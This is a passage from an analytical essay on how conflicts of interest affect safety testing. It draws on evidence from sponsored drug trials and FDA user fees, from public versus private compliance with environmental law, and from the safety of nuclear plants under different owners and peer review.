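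In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) examined whether auditors with a conflict of interest believe what they report. Participants played the buyer, the seller or one side's auditor in the sale of a fictional company, and all saw the same information. The seller's auditors valued the company more highly than the buyer's auditors did. The difference persisted when the researchers asked for private estimates and rewarded accuracy, which suggests that the auditors had come to believe their figures. Pay for accuracy seems to have worked in Gujarat, where auditors could take measurements, but it did not remove the bias in a valuation that depended on judgement. These were role-plays, though, without the reviewers, lawsuits and professional reputations that restrain working auditors.

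### Hazards that nobody can measure twice

Random assignment lets the researchers show that the changed arrangement caused the changed reports, which few studies of safety testing can do. They could do this in Gujarat because the original measurements could be checked. A boiler chimney emits much the same soot ten days later, and a college can sample it again for a modest sum. An inspector can likewise weigh a second sample of a drug or crash a second car. But a failure that happens once in a million uses leaves no reading to repeat, and an engineer who signs off a warhead or a reactor design against it is giving an opinion. Backchecks cannot reliably expose bias in such an opinion, so it matters more which expert the payer chooses and whether a second expert, who answers to someone else, also reviews the design.

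The stakes were also lower in Gujarat. Each plant had less than about $2 million of capital, and the worst a truthful audit could do was shut it down. None of the plants could have caused damage on the scale of a reactor accident, so the trial did not test how the reform would affect firms that skimp on tests because they could never pay for the harm. The reform also ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues caution that backcheckers might in time begin to collude with auditors. They also note that assignments may have to last longer than a year where an outsider needs years to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. The same would apply to a spacecraft or a nuclear submarine, where a newly assigned checker could spend the first year learning the design.

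## Medicines: trials compared by sponsor, and a regulator paid by fees

Researchers can compare thousands of drug trials. The drug's maker paid for many of them, and a government, a university or a rival company paid for others. Nobody has assigned payers to trials at random, as economists assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat.

A company first studies a new molecule in the laboratory and in animals, and then tests it on people in three phases, each with more participants than the one before. In the main trials, patients are randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment. Ideally, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who got what, a precaution called blinding. The company pays for the trials and runs them, usually through contractors. The FDA advises on the design. For an antidepressant, it recommends three to five controlled trials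 comparing the drug with both a placebo and the current standard treatment. The agency's own physicians, statisticians and chemists then review the company's data and decide whether to approve the drug. After approval, companies often run further trials to monitor safety, set the drug apart from its competitors and give sales staff results to show doctors. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average and that industry funds about 70 per cent of all trials.

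### How often the sponsor's product wins

Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for a sponsor effect, a systematic difference in results between studies with different funders. The main summary of their work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It includes 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

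| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95 per cent range | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
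| Blinding was satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 industry studies would. Industry studies' conclusions were also less likely to match their results, which suggests that part of the difference arises when researchers write up their findings.

The effect of sponsorship is well documented for claims that a product works but poorly documented for claims that it is safe. Only four papers compared results on harms by sponsor, and the range is so wide that industry studies could be a third less likely to report favourable results, or almost three times as likely.

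Lundh and colleagues also compared the studies on the standard signs of a badly run trial, such as faulty randomisation, doctors being able to foresee who would get which treatment, and patients lost before the end. Industry studies did no worse on any of these and did better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry studies have a bias that the standard checks do not detect.

### Favourable results without fraud

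A company can follow every rule of trial conduct and still influence the result through the trial's design. It can compare its drug with a placebo or a weak rival when doctors want to know how the drug compares with the best treatment. It can give the rival at a dose too low to work well, or so high that it causes side effects. It can choose an outcome on which its drug is likely to do well.

The choice of patients also matters, as Oostrom's account of the herbal remedy St John's wort shows. In a 1996 analysis without industry sponsorship, the herb worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran its own trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. Critics replied that Pfizer had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's strongest advocates did not expect it to help. Both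 findings could be correct, but a doctor who read only one would get the wrong impression.

The company may also decide whether to publish a trial's result. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each trial has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck. A company that runs ten trials has about a 22 per cent chance of at least one such result. If it publishes only that trial, readers will see a sound study with a positive result, and checking the study's methods will not reveal the other nine trials.

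Withholding results can also hide injuries. Merck tested its painkiller Vioxx after approval to show that it caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. Its chief scientist called such trials "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". According to ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, Merck hid the fact that Vioxx significantly raised the risk of stroke or heart attack. The drug left the market in 2004. Hiding a known danger is hard to describe as an innocent design decision, unlike a poor choice of comparator.

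### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom compared trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different sponsors. Comparing all industry trials with all others would be less reliable, because the two groups may have tested different drugs. The main data came from 509 published, blinded trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author or supplied the data, or if the authors declared a financial tie to the company.

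One of these pairs was Wyeth's Effexor, introduced in 1993, and Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials measured the same standard outcomes.

Oostrom's method also accounts for patients in some trials doing better whatever they take. In trials sponsored by the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47 per cent of patients on the drug improved, against 31 per cent of those on a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a gap of 2 points. The sponsor effect for this drug is the difference between the two gaps, 14 points.

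Across the whole sample, a drug's measured advantage over the others in its trial was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35. Sponsorship also made a drug 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, compared with an average of 39 per cent.

Oostrom mainly compares trials in which different companies had an interest, rather than public funding with private. Only 54 of the 509 trials involved no maker of any drug under test. The sponsor effect was 39 per cent when Oostrom compared industry-funded trials with independent ones, and 83 per cent when the comparison was only among industry-funded trials. This would be expected if companies favour their own products. When two companies each test the same pair of drugs, their biases favour opposite drugs, so the results differ more than when only one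 side has a stake. The payer's interest in the particular product therefore seems to matter more than whether the payer is a business.

### Publication and registration

Oostrom looked for differences in how the trials were run and found few. Among trials of the same pair of drugs, sponsored trials were similar to the others in dose, length, number of patients and level of illness. These observable features explained about 4 per cent of the sponsor effect, though the margin of error allows for as much as 45 per cent. Subtler choices, such as how closely staff monitored patients, could also have played a part.

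Publication explained much more of the sponsor effect. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published in journals when the company's drug did well, while the result made less difference for other trials. Adding the 77 unpublished trials that researchers had obtained reduced the sponsor effect by about 20 per cent. But of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 per cent had results in the data. If each known unpublished trial represents four, the sponsor effect falls by about half. On the stronger assumption that there were four trials for every one in the sample, and that the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, it falls by about 90 per cent. Oostrom calls these rough estimates with large margins of error.

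This also helps explain why the Cochrane review found no fault with the methods. Its checks apply only to reported studies, so they cannot detect trials that a company left unpublished.

Registration addresses this problem. Researchers enter a trial's plan in a public database before treating any patients, so outsiders can see that the trial exists and what it was meant to measure, even if the results are never published. From July 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required registration for publication in its members' journals, so a company that had not registered a trial in advance could not publish a good result there.

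Oostrom found that the sponsor effect was significantly smaller after 2005 and declined gradually as registration spread. It was also smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones, although that difference was only marginally significant. Registration may not explain all of the decline, because other practices were changing at the same time, and in 2007 Congress passed a law requiring many trials to report their results. Only about 12 per cent of the trials in the sample were registered.

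### Companies that report more than universities

The 2007 law requires certain trials to register on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, and to post their results there within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. Researchers argued for a decade about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled that question and allowed the FDA to fine offenders more than $10,000 a day.

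DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Only 41 per cent had reported on time, and 64 per cent had reported at all. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-industry sponsors, after adjustment for features such as the trial's phase and the sponsor's experience. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of any group, at 31 per cent, though only 194 of them were due.

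*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) had also found that industry-funded trials reported results on time more often than those with government or academic funding. According to MDedge, a medical news service, 17 per cent of industry-funded trials reported within one year, compared with 8 per cent of those funded by the National Institutes of Health and 6 per cent of those with other government or academic funding. DeVito and colleagues think the 2015 study included some trials the law did not cover, so its figures are less reliable than their own.

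These results contradict the idea that publicly funded science is more open than privately funded science. Companies probably report better because they have more practice and more to lose. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to comply, presumably because they have staff to handle reporting. Anderson and colleagues found that FDA oversight was associated with timely reporting. A company needs the agency's approval to sell its drugs, while a university researcher may never deal with it again. However, DeVito and colleagues found that overdue company trials were more likely than overdue non-industry trials to stay unreported.

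The sponsor in these comparisons may also not be the one paying for the trial, because the law defines a sponsor as the party that starts a trial and has authority over it. The fines could not have made much difference, because the FDA had not imposed any by 2020.

Public and academic researchers can also exaggerate a drug's benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, found larger benefits in studies without industry funding, including when it compared only studies with blinded investigators. A plausible reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to spend millions on human trials, so an exaggerated result could cost it a great deal. An academic scientist gains a publication from the same result and loses little if the drug later fails. Once a company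 has committed its money, however, it can have a reason to want favourable results.

### How drug companies came to fund the FDA

The FDA judges the trials, and drug companies now pay for most of that work. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the agency took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug in 1992, and 70 per cent of new medicines were first approved outside the United States. The FDA had a backlog of overdue applications and too few reviewers. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), Congress let it charge companies fees and spend the money on review. In exchange, the FDA agreed to meet performance goals, mainly for how quickly it would decide.

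The law must be renewed every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times. Fees covered 7 per cent of the drug-review programme's costs in the 1993 financial year and 75 per cent in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). In the 2025 financial year they covered 77 per cent, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The programme employed the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff that year.

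Drug companies have much less control over the FDA than Gujarat's factories had over their auditors. A company cannot choose its reviewers or take its application to a more lenient agency in the United States. It pays the application fee when it submits the drug, whatever the agency decides later, and the FDA pools the money instead of crediting it to the review of a particular drug. Four-fifths of the target revenue comes from annual charges on products already on the market, but one more approval adds little to the FDA's income because the law sets the total for the year and the agency calculates each charge to reach it.

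The law also lets the FDA collect and spend fees only if Congress keeps tax funding above a minimum based on 1997 spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2025 financial year the FDA spent $399 million of tax money on drug review, against a required $288 million.

The industry has more influence when the law comes up for renewal. The FDA negotiates the performance goals with the companies, and according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has generally accepted the agreed terms unchanged. The agency cannot easily do without a deal, because its fee reserves at the end of the 2025 financial year were enough for about eleven and a half weeks. The Congressional Research Service also reports critics' concern that relying on fees could affect the impartiality of FDA scientists. The pressure would come from the terms that the whole industry negotiates, most importantly on speed, so it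 could affect even a reviewer who favours no particular company.

The law at first allowed the FDA to spend fees only on reviewing companies' applications, so the new money went to speeding up decisions. Later renewals let the agency also spend fees on monitoring drugs already in use, where rare harms are more likely to appear.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his colleagues Zucker and Avorn tested whether the FDA's deadlines affected safety. No law forces the agency to meet the deadlines, but Congress ties renewal of the fees to the agency's record of meeting them. At the time, the agency had promised to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the study covered 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and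 2004. Of the 97 approved in the two months before the deadline, 14 per cent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the other 216.

The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes, and Carpenter conceded that the team had missed four or five black-box warnings, the strongest the agency requires on a label. Carpenter replied that the FDA's own records had also left out such warnings, and released the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio from more than four to about three. The percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so the result rests on few cases, although chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

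CTV News reported that the drugs approved close to a deadline included Vioxx, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol. Rezulin left the market in 2000 because of liver problems, and Baycol in 2001 because of muscle damage. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one if it had any question about safety.

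Reviewers may have rushed to finish, or cut short their questions, as the deadline approached. Another possible explanation is that drugs with ambiguous safety data take longer to review, so they may be more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause problems later. The figures for "other drugs" combine early approvals with any made after the deadline, so they cannot show which explanation is right. If reviewers did rush, the finding fits the prediction that time pressure weakens testing even when the payer stays the same. Congress could impose the same deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxes, or accept the fees without any deadlines.

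Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs that the FDA approved before and after the 1992 law and found no statistically significant difference in how often they later received a black-box warning. They concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that faster reviews had compromised safety. One co-author, Clark Nardinelli, was the FDA economist who answered Carpenter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so he was not a disinterested party.

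Both findings could still be true. The fees paid for more reviewers, which could have improved the average review, while the deadlines made the last few weeks of some reviews worse. An overall comparison of the two periods would then show little change.

Supporters credit the fees with more staff and faster reviews. FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, slides from July 2025, attributes a more predictable process and earlier access to new drugs to the fees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says median approval times are 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, and that about 70 per cent of new medicines now win their first approval in the United States. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says the fees do not change any safety standard or oblige the FDA to take short cuts.

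All three have an interest in the system, but the gain in speed is large, and it matters because patients can die waiting for a treatment as well as from taking a bad one. A review that takes 29 months because the file sits in a queue is no more rigorous than one that takes 12. The defence is weaker when it claims that nothing was given up, because standards can stay the same on paper while reviewers have less time to apply them.

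### The renewal due in 2027

The current law expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA will need new legislation to keep collecting the fees. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, said in July 2025 that he would like the fees to fall, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. The fee for an application that needs clinical data was then $4.3 million. Makary argued that lower fees would help small companies and individual inventors, but he gave priority to having a programme that works well.

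The meeting log in FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists more than 50 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with other stakeholders, such as patient and consumer groups. The count overstates the imbalance, because many of the industry sessions were small working groups on technical detail, but the companies were plainly the other party negotiating the terms.

The FDA published the proposed agreement on 14 August 2026 and took public comments until 16 October. It must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027. The agency's goals for how quickly it reviews new drugs stay the same, according to RAPS. Under one proposed change, if a factory inspection finds faults, the FDA could extend its target date for a review once, by three months, while the company responds, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII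 Commitment Letter* (2026).

Other provisions reflect what the companies want from the regulator they fund. An outside contractor would study how to reduce "avoidable" complete response letters, which the FDA sends when it declines to approve an application in its present form. The Chamber supports this study and complains that too many applications receive such letters before the agency eventually approves them. The number of letters does not show how many were avoidable. Some probably cause needless delay, but others are followed by approval because they made the company correct a real fault before patients took the drug.

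### The choice of what to test

Trial comparisons have a further limit, because companies choose which drugs to test as well as how to test them. Suppose a company tests only its most promising drugs and 57 per cent of them work, while public funders also test older or more doubtful drugs and 45 per cent of all those they test work. Unbiased trials would then produce a risk ratio of 1.27, the same as in the Cochrane review.

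Oostrom found that the drugs industry funded were more effective than those funded by governments and universities, but that industry also tested its drugs against weaker competitors. Only the first is a legitimate reason for better results. Any comparison that combines different drugs mixes the two effects.

Comparing the same pairs removes this problem, but others remain. On average, sponsored trials took place about four years earlier than other trials of the same pair. Allowing for time since approval reduced the sponsor effect from 0.17 to 0.14 standard deviations. The sponsor also controlled most of what happened in its trials, from the choice of investigators to the decision to publish. The data therefore cannot show what would happen if a company paid for a trial but had no say in it.

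About 86 per cent of the drugs' appearances in these trials came after FDA approval, so Oostrom's estimate applies less directly to the evidence the agency uses to approve drugs. Oostrom calculated that properly discounting sponsored results might mean 10 per cent fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs, but noted that approvals would not change if regulators already allow for the sponsor's role. The FDA is better placed to allow for sponsorship than a doctor who relies on journals, because companies send it their trial reports whether or not they are published.

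The method also works only for drugs that more than one party has tested, and these are mostly older. Before approval, the maker usually runs the trials itself, so a new medicine, whose rarer harms are still unknown, usually has no independent trial to compare with the maker's own. Among drugs that did not yet face generic competition, Oostrom found no pair whose trials differed in sponsorship.

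## Public and private operators under the same rules

Power plants, hospitals and waterworks can show how public and private owners compare when they do the same job. In the United States, cities, states and companies all run them under the same federal laws, and the same regulators decide whether each has broken the rules. Drug trials cannot provide this comparison because governments seldom bring a drug to market.

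### Who breaks environmental law more often

Konisky and Teodoro tested their theory that public bodies break rules more often than firms, using records from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They examined compliance with the Clean Air Act at 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and with the Safe Drinking Water Act at 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities. The comparison controlled for state, year, each facility's recent violations, and income, poverty and unemployment in the surrounding county.

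| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean-air rule | 9 per cent more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20 per cent more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14 per cent more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29 per cent more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1 per cent less likely | No |
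| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20 per cent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3 per cent less likely | No |

The clean-air gaps are smaller than the percentages make them look. In an average year, about 11 per cent of the plants and hospitals were breaking a clean-air rule, and about 5 per cent had high-priority violations, which usually means failing to meet a pollution standard. Public ownership added about one percentage point to each figure. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports to the EPA under the Clean Air Act, public ones still did worse, but chance could explain the difference.

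One explanation for weaker compliance and enforcement among public operators is political. Public bodies need approval from elected officials to spend more on compliance, and regulators expect to lose more appeals against them than against firms. Regulators may also punish public bodies less because they depend on the services those bodies provide or sympathise with their managers as fellow public servants.

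Tight budgets are a simpler possible explanation. Public hospitals and utilities often serve people whom private firms would turn away, and a poor town may break a rule because it cannot afford the equipment, even if its managers fear a fine. The adjustment for county income accounts for only part of this effect. Konisky and Teodoro also count the difficulty of raising money among the political burdens of compliance, so their results cannot distinguish a town that will not pay from one that cannot.

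Penalties could help to tell the two apart, since a fine should do little to change an operator that lacks the money to comply. In the University of Kansas paper *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states under the Clean Water Act between 1997 and 2016. Government facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while private ones showed no significant change. Public managers could apparently improve when pressed, perhaps because a penalty helped them argue for funds. This counts against both the budget explanation and Konisky and Teodoro's claim that penalties work less well on public bodies.

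The other Clean Water Act findings vary by type of public facility. Municipal sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities did, but regulators also acted against them more often. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones and received less attention from regulators. These facilities resemble those in Konisky and Teodoro's clean-air sample, which regulators also treated leniently but which broke the rules more often than private ones. On this evidence, public ownership alone does not reliably predict whether an operator will comply.

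### Water samples that nobody took

Most of these violations concern what a facility released, but drinking-water monitoring violations concern the testing. A water supplier pays for its own tests and takes its own samples, and a state agency usually judges the results. The supplier commits a monitoring violation if it fails to take enough samples, analyse them properly or report them on time.

Konisky and Teodoro found more monitoring and reporting violations at public utilities than at private ones, but Fu, Liu and Swallow found fewer in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*. They used records from 1988 to 2017 for about 318,000 water systems of every size, including restaurants and campgrounds with their own wells. Public systems had about 0.09 fewer of these violations per system each year, or roughly one fewer every eleven years, but they exceeded contamination limits more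 often than private systems.

Size seems to account for much of the disagreement. Konisky and Teodoro left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, and most private systems are far smaller. When Fu and colleagues let the effect of ownership vary with size, they found that among systems serving more than 50,000 people, public ones had about 0.14 more monitoring violations a year than private ones. Only 184 private systems were that large, so this estimate is less certain than the one for small systems.

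Private owners may have a reason to skip tests. A supplier that misses a sample may only have to send it in later, whereas one that finds contamination may have to hire engineers or replace pipes. Regulators issued formal orders for about 9 per cent of contamination violations and 4 per cent of monitoring violations. Fu and colleagues also read the comments in the EPA's database and found that many private systems never submitted the missing sample. They suspect that some owners skip tests to avoid learning of a costly problem. If so, the private systems' better contamination record partly reflects tests they did not run. Missed tests may also be due to carelessness, such as a campground owner forgetting to take a sample.

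### Reactors sold into competitive markets

Nuclear power allows a comparison in which the possible harm is much larger. From the late 1990s, many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged prices that state commissions set to cover their costs plus a return on investment, whereas the buyers sold power at wholesale market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

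Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare the reactors that changed hands with those that did not. The whole industry was improving, so the method measures how much more the sold reactors improved than the others. For example, if the sold reactors went from 1.0 emergency shutdowns a year before the sale to 0.5 afterwards, while the others went from 1.0 to 0.7 over the same years, the estimated effect of the sale would be the extra drop of 0.2. The method assumes that without the sales both groups would have improved at the same pace.

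Hausman used four measures: unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the rest. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare, so the more cautious conclusion is that safety did not get worse. Economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that output rose by about 10 per cent after the sales, mostly because outages were shorter, so the plants had more operating hours in which something could go wrong.

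Hausman's explanation is that competition made breakdowns more expensive for the owner. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. Around 2012, wholesale power typically sold for $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour and a reactor cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, according to Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*. Each day offline therefore cost a competitive owner roughly $0.8 million to $1.1 million in lost profit. A price-regulated utility could usually recover its reasonable costs from customers, so it gained less from preventing an outage.

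The same incentive that encourages maintenance in ordinary weeks can make an owner reluctant to stop a reactor for repair when prices are high. Taylor and Wolak point out that prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $3 million an hour above its running costs, so a manager who suspects a fault has a strong reason to delay a shutdown until the price falls.

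Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much smaller improvement when they repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns and corrected what they saw as errors in data and method. The improvement was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman answered their criticisms in a published comment. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, safety did not collapse as predicted.

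The sellers were mostly private too. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) describes the sales as transfers from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent producers that profited from higher output. The reactors that were not sold belonged mainly to other private utilities, with a few in public hands. Hausman's result therefore concerns how strongly an owner's profit depends on running the plant well, and is almost no evidence about state ownership. Even the difference in incentives was not uniform, because in 1988 California had fixed the price of power from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running costs, which gave its price-regulated owner nearly the same incentive as a competitive seller.

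The sales also transferred many reactors to companies that specialised in nuclear power, and the number of operators in the country fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, according to Taylor and Wolak. A specialist with ten plants can move experienced staff between them and apply one set of procedures, so some of the benefit may have come from expertise that a price-regulated company could also have supplied.

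Reactor ownership varies more abroad, although the available data measure reliability rather than safety. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reactors worldwide and found that opening electricity markets was associated with large gains in the United States and Canada, but modest gains or none elsewhere. Between 2009 and 2018, American reactors lost 1.9 per cent of their possible output to unplanned faults. State-owned operators in China and South Korea lost less, 0.9 and 1.5 per cent, while France's largely state-owned fleet lost 8.9 per cent. Owners or governments supply these figures, and China's reactors are mostly new. Even so, state ownership is associated with both some of the best and some of the worst records.

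### Inspectors on site and rivals as judges

Regulation, as well as competition, kept American reactor owners careful. During the years Hausman studied, the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. They worked there daily, could enter any part of it, and moved on after several years so that they would not grow too close to the staff. Hausman's explanation depends on the NRC's power to shut a plant down, because an unnoticed fault costs the owner nothing until it causes an accident.

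In September 2026, senators wrote to the NRC's chairman that the agency was revising 47 regulations and had already changed how it oversees reactors. They asked whether it had assessed the combined effect on safety (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Hausman warned that the result might not hold if safety regulation became less strict.

The owners also check one another. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit funded by its member companies. INPO sends teams to each plant to examine the staff's knowledge, the condition of equipment, the quality of procedures and the management. By 2010 it had done more than 1,200 of these reviews, over 16 per plant.

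Nuclear companies pay for their own checkers, which may create the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat's pollution audits, but each company has a reason to want the others checked strictly, because a serious accident at one reactor could close all the others. A Gujarati factory lost nothing when another factory's auditor lied. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". A company also cannot switch to a more lenient institute, because there is only one.

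INPO grades each plant from one to five. Once a year the chief executives meet in a closed session, where INPO's president shows them every company's grade by name. One executive called it "management by embarrassment". Poor grades can also raise a company's premiums for damage to its plants, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets prices. Liability insurers were already linking premiums to safety by 1987. According to Dubin and Rothwell, a plant's record could then cut its premium by up to 20 per cent or raise it by up to 30 per cent. An insurer with access to INPO's reviews comes closer to meeting Shavell's condition that insurers must see how careful a firm is.

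INPO's independence has limits. Its founders wanted directors from outside the industry but settled for a board of utility executives because they feared that the companies would reject outsiders. The public, who would suffer from an accident, cannot read INPO's reports. INPO at first sent them to every member. In a history of INPO that Taylor and Wolak quote, the political scientist Joseph Rees found the reports so tactful that reviewers seemed to be holding back criticism. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive says discussions became franker.

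At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure helped force out senior managers. Successive INPO reviews found that the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, tolerated poor standards, but little changed. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met him privately. An industry panel then criticised the senior managers so harshly that the board pushed them into early retirement, and their successors made the changes. The company already had a strong reason to listen to its peers, because it had lost revenue after the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, on learning that control-room operators slept on duty.

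### Northeast Utilities and the cost of waiting

Northeast Utilities, a private, price-regulated company, ran the three Millstone reactors in Connecticut under the same inspectors and the same INPO reviews. In the 1990s it expected competition and held down spending on its nuclear plants. George Galatis, one of its engineers, objected that workers were moving hot fuel into a storage pool sooner after shutdown than the licence allowed. The company resisted for many months, and Galatis took the complaint to the NRC.

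By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were offline, and the NRC required a vote of its commissioners before any of them could restart. One returned to service in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never ran again. The company spent far more on repairs and replacement power than it had saved, and in 1999 it pleaded guilty to federal felony charges and paid $10 million. In *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2005), Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal argue that the company's managers chose to cut costs and accepted a growing risk of a long shutdown.

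Millstone weakens the claim that the cost of an outage keeps owners careful. The cost was enormous, but it came years after the savings, and the managers who cut spending could hope to avoid it. The case also complicates Hausman's comparison, because Northeast Utilities was cutting costs in anticipation of competition while it was still, in Hausman's terms, price-regulated. The plant's worst years came before its sale in 2001, which could make the later improvement look larger.

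Resident inspectors and peer reviews did not stop the decline early. NRC staff had known about the fuel practice for years and let it continue until an employee forced the issue. Employees may still keep quiet about safety problems. The NRC (2026) reported that its inspectors had found a "chilled work environment", in which staff hesitate to raise safety concerns, at the private nuclear company Holtec.

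The Tennessee Valley Authority had similar trouble despite being owned by the federal government. In 1985 it shut down all five of its operating reactors over safety problems, and none ran again until 1988.

### Clean records and rare disasters

An operator can comply with a rule without testing rigorously. A power plant, for example, can stay under its emission limit without anyone looking hard for faults. The drinking-water records are the closest to a measure of testing, but they mostly show whether a supplier submitted its samples on time. A complete set of reports can also include results from tests that nobody performed, as the invented readings in Gujarat showed.

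Counts of safety events have a related weakness, because operators report many of the events themselves. Bizet (2017) found that French nuclear stations under closer watch by local groups followed the reporting rules better but took no more care over safety. A station could therefore report more events just because it was more honest. Emergency shutdowns at American nuclear stations are hard to hide, so they are a better measure than small fires or minor breaches.

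The public operators in these studies also had little in common with a weapons programme. Of the 346 public power plants in Konisky and Teodoro's study, local governments owned 302 and the federal government owned 15. A town that exceeds an emission limit does not risk national disaster, so the results provide little evidence about whether a state would be more careful if its survival were at stake.

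The worst accidents are too rare for any of these comparisons to detect a difference in how often they happen. If a reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one a century on average. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below that level would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or three centuries for the American fleet. A change of owner could double the risk without changing any figure in Hausman's data. Private utilities owned Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi, and the Soviet state owned Chernobyl. The plants had different designs and regulators, and three accidents are too few to rank public owners against private ones.

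## Nuclear weapons: a state programme with existential stakes

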